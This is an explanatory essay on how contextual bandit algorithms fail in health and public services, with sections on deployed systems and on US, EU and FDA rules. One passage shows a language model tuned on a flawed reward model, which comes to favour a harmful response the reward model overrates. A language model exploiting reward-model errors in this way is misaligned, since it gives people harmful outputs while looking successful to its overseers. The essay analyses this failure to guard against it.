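Outcome-dependent delay is common in medicine. Doctors may report a bleed the same day but confirm a success only after three months. Suppose a new dose works for seven of its first ten patients. After a week, the records may contain three failures and no successes. Sometimes a success is never recorded, because people report strokes to the hospital but nobody reports that a stroke did not happen. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) gives an equivalent example from marketing, where a shop sees a purchase but is never told when a customer decides not to buy. The paper proves a regret bound of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that accounts for this.

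When outcomes go missing at random, the regret bound increases by a limited amount. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, study bandits without contexts and find that if a share γ of outcomes is observed, the bound rises by a factor of 1/√γ. Losing 36% of the outcomes therefore raises it by 25%.

Outcomes that are not missing at random can mislead the system permanently. Suppose the low dose works for 70% of patients, all of whom return for their check-up. Half of those on the medium dose have side effects. That dose works for 90% of patients without side effects and 30% of those with them, or 60% overall. Everyone without side effects returns, but only a third of those with them do. Among the patients who return, the medium dose has worked for 75%. A standard algorithm will come to prefer the medium dose, and will lose about 0.1 successes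 per patient for as long as it runs.

If the hospital knows who had side effects, it can correct this. Mahrooghi and colleagues estimate the success rate separately for patients with and without them, then weight the two rates by each group's share of patients. Here this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the true rate. Their algorithm's regret is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, whereas any algorithm that doesn't use such information has regret proportional to T on some problem.

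The correction works only if, among patients with the same side effects, returning is unrelated to the outcome. Without that assumption or a similar one, no amount of data can show which dose is better. In the example, 50% of all patients on the medium dose return with a success, 17% return with a failure and 33% don't return. The true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, so the medium dose could be better or worse than the low one.

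### When treatment affects later patients

Suppose a hospital can choose between two antibiotics. At first, the broad one cures 90% of infections and the narrow one 80%. Each use of the broad one makes local bacteria slightly more resistant, which lowers the cure rate of both drugs by 0.004 percentage points. The table shows what happens over 10,000 patients.

| | Always broad | Always narrow |
|---|---|---|
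| Patients cured | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Bandit regret | 0 | 1,000 |

Ranking the two policies by regret puts them in the wrong order. Always using the broad drug has no regret, because it is always 10 points better for the patient who has just arrived. The resistance it causes doesn't add to regret, because it lowers the comparator's rewards by exactly as much as the system's.

The assumptions behind OFUL's bound can all hold in this example. If the hospital records the current level of resistance as a feature, cure rates are exactly linear, and OFUL allows features to depend on earlier actions. The bound is then correct, and a system that satisfies it will learn to use the broad drug. The same happens with other algorithms if the context includes the level of resistance. Levy and colleagues, for instance, judge the comparator on the contexts that occurred, even if those contexts depended on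 the system's choices. The drift bound of Hu and colleagues doesn't help either, because it requires the path of the weights to be fixed in advance, which excludes changes that the system causes.

Recommendations can have similar effects. For example, a reader might at first click on 60% of sensational articles and 50% of in-depth ones, but after months of seeing only sensational articles, click on 40% and 20%. A system that recommends only sensational articles has zero regret throughout, even though the reader would now be clicking more often if they had seen only in-depth articles and kept clicking on 50% of them.

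Measuring this harm requires comparing the system's results with what another policy would have achieved from the start, as Plaut and colleagues do for irreversible decisions. This makes the problem one of reinforcement learning, and a single hospital has only one history, so it cannot observe what would have happened under the other policy.

### When the recorded reward is wrong

Let m(x, a) be the expected recorded reward and μ(x, a) the true one, and suppose they never differ by more than e. For any policy π and any action a,

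μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, a) ≤ [m(x, π(x)) + e] − [m(x, a) − e] = m(x, π(x)) − m(x, a) + 2e.

Take π to be the truly best policy and add up all T patients. The recorded regret against π is never more than the recorded regret against the policy that looks best in the records. Therefore

true regret ≤ recorded regret + 2eT.

The last term can't be made smaller in general. Suppose the low dose works for 70% of patients and the medium dose for 60%, but the records understate the first by 5 points and overstate the second by 5. Both appear to work for 65%. A system that always gives the medium dose has a recorded regret of zero and a true regret of 0.1 per patient, which is exactly 2e. Over 10,000 patients, it loses 1,000 successes. More data can't help, because every new record contains the same error. (If harm has no upper limit and the records omit it, there may be no finite e at all.)

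The proof requires e to cover every patient and every dose, so a small average error isn't enough. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict rewards from old records, and only 1% of them involve the high dose. The model is exact for the other doses but predicts 0.9 for the high dose when the true reward is 0.3, so its average error on the records is 0.006. If the best dose has a true reward of 0.7, a policy that maximises predicted reward gives everyone the high dose and loses 0.4 per patient.

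Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret for the final policy, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy trained on the learned reward can have high regret. In the dosing example, if every dose makes up at least 1% of the records, the loss per patient is at most 100 times the average error, so to guarantee a loss below 0.05, the hospital would need an average error below 0.0005.

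The paper also covers tuning language models on human feedback, which is a contextual bandit problem with the prompt as the context and the response as the action. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of responses, then tune the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the language model doesn't drift towards responses outside the reward model's training data. Fluri and colleagues prove that mismatches can occur despite this penalty.

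With the standard penalty of strength β, the best tuned model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(learned reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times. The true reward for that response is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other response has a reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts correctly. The reward model's average error on the original model's responses is then only 0.0001. But with β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds of the harmful response by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the tuned model gives it 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 1.5% of the time. A stronger penalty therefore helps, but it also limits how much the model can improve, and the average error doesn't show whether β is too small.

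A dosing system that keeps learning from true outcomes would soon correct its overestimate of the high dose's reward, but a system that optimises a fixed reward model would not.

### What the records can reveal

A hospital can look for some of these failures in its logged data: the features, doses and outcomes of past patients.

| Failure | Visible in the records | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Gaps between predicted and actual success for common doses | Errors for doses that similar patients rarely or never receive |
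| Different patients | Changes in recorded features | Changes in unrecorded features |
| Changed effects | Falling success of a dose still in use | Improvement in a dose the system has abandoned |
| Late or missing outcomes | How many are missing, and for which doses | What happened to those patients |
| Effects on later patients | A general decline in success | Whether the system caused it |
| Wrong reward | Nothing, if the records contain only that reward | The size of e |

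Comparing a model's predictions with observed outcomes can prove the model wrong but can't prove it right. Foster and colleagues remark that it doesn't seem possible to estimate the level of model error without knowing the true expected rewards. Estimating one dose's success rate in one group of patients to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 outcomes. A hospital that describes its patients by 39 features can do this for only a few broad groups.

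Exploration makes changes easier to detect. SquareCB gives each dose to at least 640 of 20,000 patients, which is enough to measure the dose's overall success rate to within about 4 percentage points. This includes doses that the system would otherwise have dropped.

For the last two failures in the table, the hospital needs data from outside the system. To detect the harm from antibiotic resistance, it would have to compare itself with hospitals that use a different policy. Randomising antibiotics within one hospital would not reveal this harm, because resistant bacteria spread to patients in both groups. To check the reward, the hospital would have to follow a random sample of patients on each dose until the outcome that matters is known, which may take years for a blood thinner.

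## Bandits in use in health and public services, and what regulators ask for

Designers who deploy bandit algorithms can't measure regret. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) consider a regret bound useful but impossible to verify in practice, because nobody knows the optimal policy. Designers often start with an algorithm that has a good bound and then alter it to suit the application. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that regret may still be high if the assumptions fail, the rewards are too noisy, there are too few decisions, or the alterations weaken the algorithm.

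The table describes four systems that have made decisions about real people since 2019.

| System | People | Choice | Aim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure | Walking suggestion or none, five times a day | More steps in the next 30 minutes | Simulations, a small pilot, later analysis of the trial |
| Oralytics | 70 people at risk of dental disease | Message or none, twice a day | Better brushing | A small pilot, later analysis of the trial |
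| PEARL | 13,463 Fitbit users, a quarter of them assigned to the bandit | One of 12 combinations of message theme and time, once a day | More steps in the next 24 hours | Randomised trial with three other groups |
| Eva | Travellers entering Greece in summer 2020 | Whom to test for COVID-19 | More infections found | Comparison with modelled alternatives |

### HeartSteps: allowing for the burden of messages

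*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for the second HeartSteps trial. The context includes the user's location, recent step counts, use of the app and the local temperature. The reward is the logarithm of the step count in the half hour after each decision. The algorithm is a modified form of Thompson sampling that learns separately for each user and updates every night. Each user provides at most 450 decisions in 90 days, so the model uses only five weights to describe how the benefit of a suggestion depends on the context.

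An ordinary contextual bandit does not account for people tiring of frequent messages, so HeartSteps keeps a running count of suggestions for each user. At each decision time, it multiplies the count by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. A suggestion counts half as much after about 14 decision times, or nearly three days. A simple model uses this count to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce future rewards. The algorithm sends the suggestion with the probability that its immediate benefit exceeds that reduction.

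Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the future loss is 0.05. The algorithm sends the suggestion with a probability of 69%. Without the future loss, the calculated probability would be 84%, and the algorithm would lower it to 80%, the maximum its designers allow.

Liao and colleagues also protect the algorithm against errors in its model of how much people would walk without a suggestion. Let A be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of sending one. The regression uses A − p instead of A to estimate the effect of a suggestion. Since A − p averages zero in every context, errors in predicting walking without a suggestion don't bias this estimate, as long as the model of the effect is right.

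Other safeguards are simpler. A mask stops the app from sending suggestions when its sensors indicate that the user may be driving. The designers also kept the probability of a suggestion between 10% and 80%, so that the algorithm keeps learning and researchers can analyse the data. (Ghosh and colleagues give the range in the trial as 20% to 80%.) As with the clipped oracle, these limits add a loss in every round where one action is better than the other.

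Liao and colleagues prove no regret bound for this algorithm. They mention the strong guarantees for Thompson sampling, but those don't cover the estimate of future cost, and Agrawal and Goyal's proof requires much wider random draws. A standard bound would not have helped much. With five weights, 450 decisions and the constants from the dosing example, OFUL's Theorem 3 bounds regret at about 1,480, more than three times the largest possible loss.

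The designers instead tested the algorithm on simulated users, built from the records of an earlier 42-day study in which 37 adults had received suggestions at random. The new algorithm earned more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37. The average gain was about 0.07 per decision, or roughly 7% more steps if the logarithm is natural. However, the simulated users' rewards followed a linear model with the same features the algorithm used, so the test was easier than real use.

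A pilot with eight people then revealed two problems that a regret bound would not have revealed. One person stopped benefiting from suggestions, but the algorithm still sent them with a probability of 20% to 40%, or one to two a day. Another responded well at first and then began to lose interest, but the algorithm took about six days to lower the probability. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the trial, the algorithm should send fewer suggestions when a user stops responding, to give the person a break. Liao and colleagues found the delay by looking at individual records and began revising the algorithm.

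### Did HeartSteps learn anything about its users?

After the trial, Ghosh and colleagues examined whether the algorithm had adapted to individual users. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, it had almost always or almost never predicted that suggestions would help. Such patterns can result from learning, but an algorithm that randomises its choices can also produce them by chance.

To test this, Ghosh and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with users for whom suggestions had no effect. About 20% of these trials produced a more extreme number of seemingly clear cases, so the count of 18 is weak evidence. The direction of the predictions was more informative, because the algorithm had predicted a consistent benefit for 17 users, more than in any simulated trial. They also examined the 18 users individually and concluded that chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 of them.

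The same method showed that the algorithm had learned to treat many users differently depending on how much their activity at that time of day varied from day to day. The designers had also expected engagement with the app to matter, but apparent differences based on engagement were no more common than chance would produce. This analysis can show that the algorithm found real patterns, but it can't measure how much more people walked because of it.

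*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that HeartSteps has been deployed four times, and that the target population, technology and messages changed between deployments. A regret bound that assumes fixed weights could not carry over from one deployment to the next.

### Oralytics: checking that the intended algorithm is running

Oralytics gives each participant an electric toothbrush with sensors. Before each morning and evening brushing, an algorithm decides whether to send a message to the participant's phone, such as feedback on earlier brushing. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the algorithm makes 140 decisions per person over ten weeks. With 70 participants, that is 9,800 decisions, close to the 10,000 patients in many of the earlier examples.

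The designers had brushing records from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. Nobody in that study had received a message, so any simulation built from the records has to assume how messages affect brushing.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a ten-person pilot in spring 2023, the main trial that autumn, and how the team planned an automatic system to monitor the algorithm. Such monitoring can catch failures that a regret proof does not cover, because the proof applies only to the algorithm as written. If a toothbrush stops transmitting data, or a server fails to update the model, participants receive messages from a different algorithm, about which nothing has been proved.

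*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) calls the final algorithm a generalisation of Thompson sampling for contextual bandits. The paper lists two key contributions, an account of the design decisions and a resampling analysis, and neither is a regret bound. The resampling analysis uses the trial's data to reconsider the design decisions and study the algorithm's behaviour.

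### PEARL: a large trial with a control group

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report the strongest test of the four. They randomly divided 13,463 Fitbit users into four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages from the study. The other three received one message a day from the same library, but a different method chose its theme and time:

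- a random draw;
- a fixed rule based on the person's answers to a survey about barriers to exercise;
- a contextual bandit that used personal details, survey answers, recent steps and earlier feedback.

The bandit predicted rewards with decision trees. The team retrained it every week on the pooled data and tested each new version on held-out data before deploying it. Behavioural experts wrote or checked the messages, and participants could turn notifications off.

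The table shows how many more steps a day the bandit group gained than each other group, relative to the month before the study.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not statistically significant) |
| Fixed rule | 238 | 135 (not statistically significant) |

Lee and colleagues say they prespecified four comparisons for the second month, which was the main test, and none was statistically significant. The comparison between the bandit and no messages was not one of the four, although the abstract reports it under the primary analyses. They also registered the trial retrospectively. So the trial gives reasonable evidence that the bandit's messages were better than none, but weak evidence that learning improved on random choice beyond the first month.

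The analysis is also limited to 7,711 people, or 57% of those who enrolled. Many of the others withdrew or didn't wear their tracker enough. Lee and colleagues found that the data were not missing completely at random, so the results could be biased, as a success rate can be when it counts only patients who return for a check-up.

The control group also shows why before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. People who received no messages still walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study. The bandit group gained about 676, so more than half of its improvement might have happened without the messages. The eight people in the HeartSteps pilot took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in their first week, but the pilot had no control group to show how much of the increase came from the suggestions.

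PEARL's bandit used ε-greedy, which chooses a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest predicted reward. Lee and colleagues chose it because it was easy to interpret, needed little computation and balanced exploring and exploiting in a simple way. They define ε as the probability of a random choice and set it to 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which contradicts that definition. Depending on which part is wrong, between 70% and 80% of the bandit's messages were random, or between 20% and 30%. If the higher figures are right, the trial compared mostly random messages with entirely random ones, which would make it hard to detect a benefit from learning.

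In either case, the share of random messages doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. If a random message is worse on average than the best one, regret against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of decisions. For a message about walking, this loss may be acceptable because the random messages let the algorithm learn when people's habits change.

### Eva: deciding whom to test at the border

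Greece reopened to travellers in summer 2020 without enough COVID-19 tests for everyone. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that allocated the tests using travellers' demographic information and earlier travellers' test results. Eva had to send most tests to groups with high estimated infection rates while reserving some for groups about which little was known. The government also used Eva's estimates to inform border policy.

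Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based only on countries' published figures for cases, deaths or positive tests would have.

These comparisons come from models of what other policies would have found, because the whole border used Eva and there was no control group. They, rather than a regret bound, are the main evidence for the system. Exploration was also much less dangerous here than in the dosing example, because testing someone from a poorly understood group does that person little harm. The main drawback is that an infected traveller may go untested as a result.

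### Replaying past patients

A hospital would find it hard to justify using an untested algorithm to dose patients. A replay study is a safer first step, in which the algorithm makes decisions about past patients and researchers use the records to score those decisions. Bastani and Bayati's warfarin study took this approach.

Bastani and Bayati's algorithm uses the LASSO, a regression method that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It also gives each dose to some patients on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the dose has performed. Unlike the designers of HeartSteps, Bastani and Bayati prove a bound on their algorithm's expected regret. The bound is of order s²(log T + log p)², where T is the number of patients, p is the number of recorded features and s is the number of features that affect the outcome. With 5,528 patients, 39 features and all constants set to 1, the bound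 is below the number of patients only if at most six features matter, so the replay is more informative about performance.

Bastani and Bayati conclude that their algorithm beats physicians at giving a majority of patients the correct dose, but they compare it only with the fixed starting dose physicians use, before any adjustment. The study therefore supports the claim that an algorithm could choose better starting doses, but not that it could replace the doctors who monitor patients afterwards.

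Unlike the warfarin data, most records don't include the right dose, so researchers can score an algorithm's choice only when it matches the dose the patient was given. They can correct for this by weighting each match by 1/p, where p is the probability that the original decision-maker would choose that dose. EXP4 weights losses in the same way. If doctors had given the high dose at random to 10% of 5,528 patients, about 553 records would show its results, and each match on that dose would count ten times.

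Doctors don't choose treatments at random, and nobody knows exactly how likely they were to make each choice. If they gave the high dose mainly to robust patients, and the records don't include frailty, a replay will make the high dose look safer than it is. In HeartSteps, the algorithm recorded its own probabilities, and a floor of 10% means that no suggestion counts more than ten times in a replay. A regret bound does not account for this practical benefit of randomising.

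Even perfect records can't show how people would react to the system. Doctors might ignore its recommendations, or rely on them too much and check patients less often. A replay also can't show effects on later patients, such as antibiotic resistance. If researchers shuffle the order of the patients, it can't show how the algorithm performs as conditions change over time.

### US federal agencies and high-impact AI

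The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), contains the main rules for AI in US federal agencies. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to public services, whether or not a human oversees the decision. AI for patient treatment is presumed to be high-impact, so a dosing system in a federal hospital would normally qualify. The memorandum doesn't govern private hospitals' use of AI.

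Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers the expected benefits compared with existing processes, data quality, possible harms and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

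Once the system is in use, the agency must:

- monitor it for harm, for changes in the system and for changes in its data or surroundings;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm;
- give affected people access to human review and appeal, when appropriate;
- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

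An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver. The officer can grant one if a requirement would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted.

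The memorandum also requires reassessment after a "significant modification", a change that alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. A bandit's nightly updates would rarely do this individually, but a hundred together might. An agency would therefore do well to decide in advance how much the system's choices may change before it repeats the assessment.

Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from these practices, but agencies must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. This exemption fits bandits poorly because they usually explore most at the start, when it may leave the first patients with fewer compulsory protections.

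### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after it enters use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.

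Every bandit has such a feedback loop, because its choices determine which outcomes it observes. This is how the simple system that tried each dose once could keep choosing the worse one. Exploration is the standard remedy, and a sublinear regret bound is evidence that it works when the assumptions hold. But exploration also exposes patients to doses that look worse, so exploring without limit would not satisfy a developer's wider duty to reduce risk.

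Under Article 43, a change to a learning system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the initial conformity assessment. A provider that documents how a bandit will update and how far its performance may change could therefore avoid seeking a new assessment for each update.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as decisions about public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

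### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers a similar arrangement. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should describe the changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

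The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The National Law Review dates the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), to August 18, 2025. The guidance recommends what a plan should contain but doesn't create new legal duties.

A bandit that changes after every patient would be hard to fit into such a plan if the manufacturer has to validate each change separately. Updating in batches is easier to control, and PEARL's weekly retraining, with a test before each new version, already resembles this. FALCON, which refits its model about log T times, would need only about 14 updates for 20,000 patients if each batch were twice as long as the last. But the final batch would contain about half of all patients, and an error that passed validation could affect all of them. A manufacturer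 could add earlier updates or an emergency stop, but it would have to check whether FALCON's proof still applies.

### Legal duties beside a regret bound

Neither M-25-21 nor Article 15 mentions regret bounds or any comparable mathematical guarantee, and Vecchione doesn't list such a bound among the parts of an FDA plan. The table compares the main duties with what a bound could contribute.

| Duty | What a regret bound contributes | What is still missing |
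|---|---|---|
| Test before use (M-25-21) | A limit on total loss under stated assumptions | Evidence that the assumptions hold for these patients |
| Compare with existing processes (M-25-21) | A direct comparison, if the bound uses current practice as its baseline | Reliable data on current practice |
| Monitor for harm and change (M-25-21) | Confidence widths that can serve as certificates for individual decisions | Harms outside the recorded reward, and errors in the model |
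| Control feedback loops (Article 15) | Proof that the system can recover from misleading early results | Protection for the people on whom it explores |
| Validate planned changes (FDA) | A precise description of the update rule and its assumptions | A check of each new version |
| Provide oversight and appeals (M-25-21) | Nothing | People with the time and authority to intervene |

Ordinary regret bounds and legal duties differ most in how they treat the comparison with existing processes. An agency has to show what people gain or lose relative to the present service, whereas most bounds compare the algorithm with an unknown best policy. Conservative bandits come closer to meeting the legal duty because their guarantee is relative to current practice. None of the four deployed systems used a conservative bandit, and only PEARL had a randomised control group for making the comparison by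 experiment.
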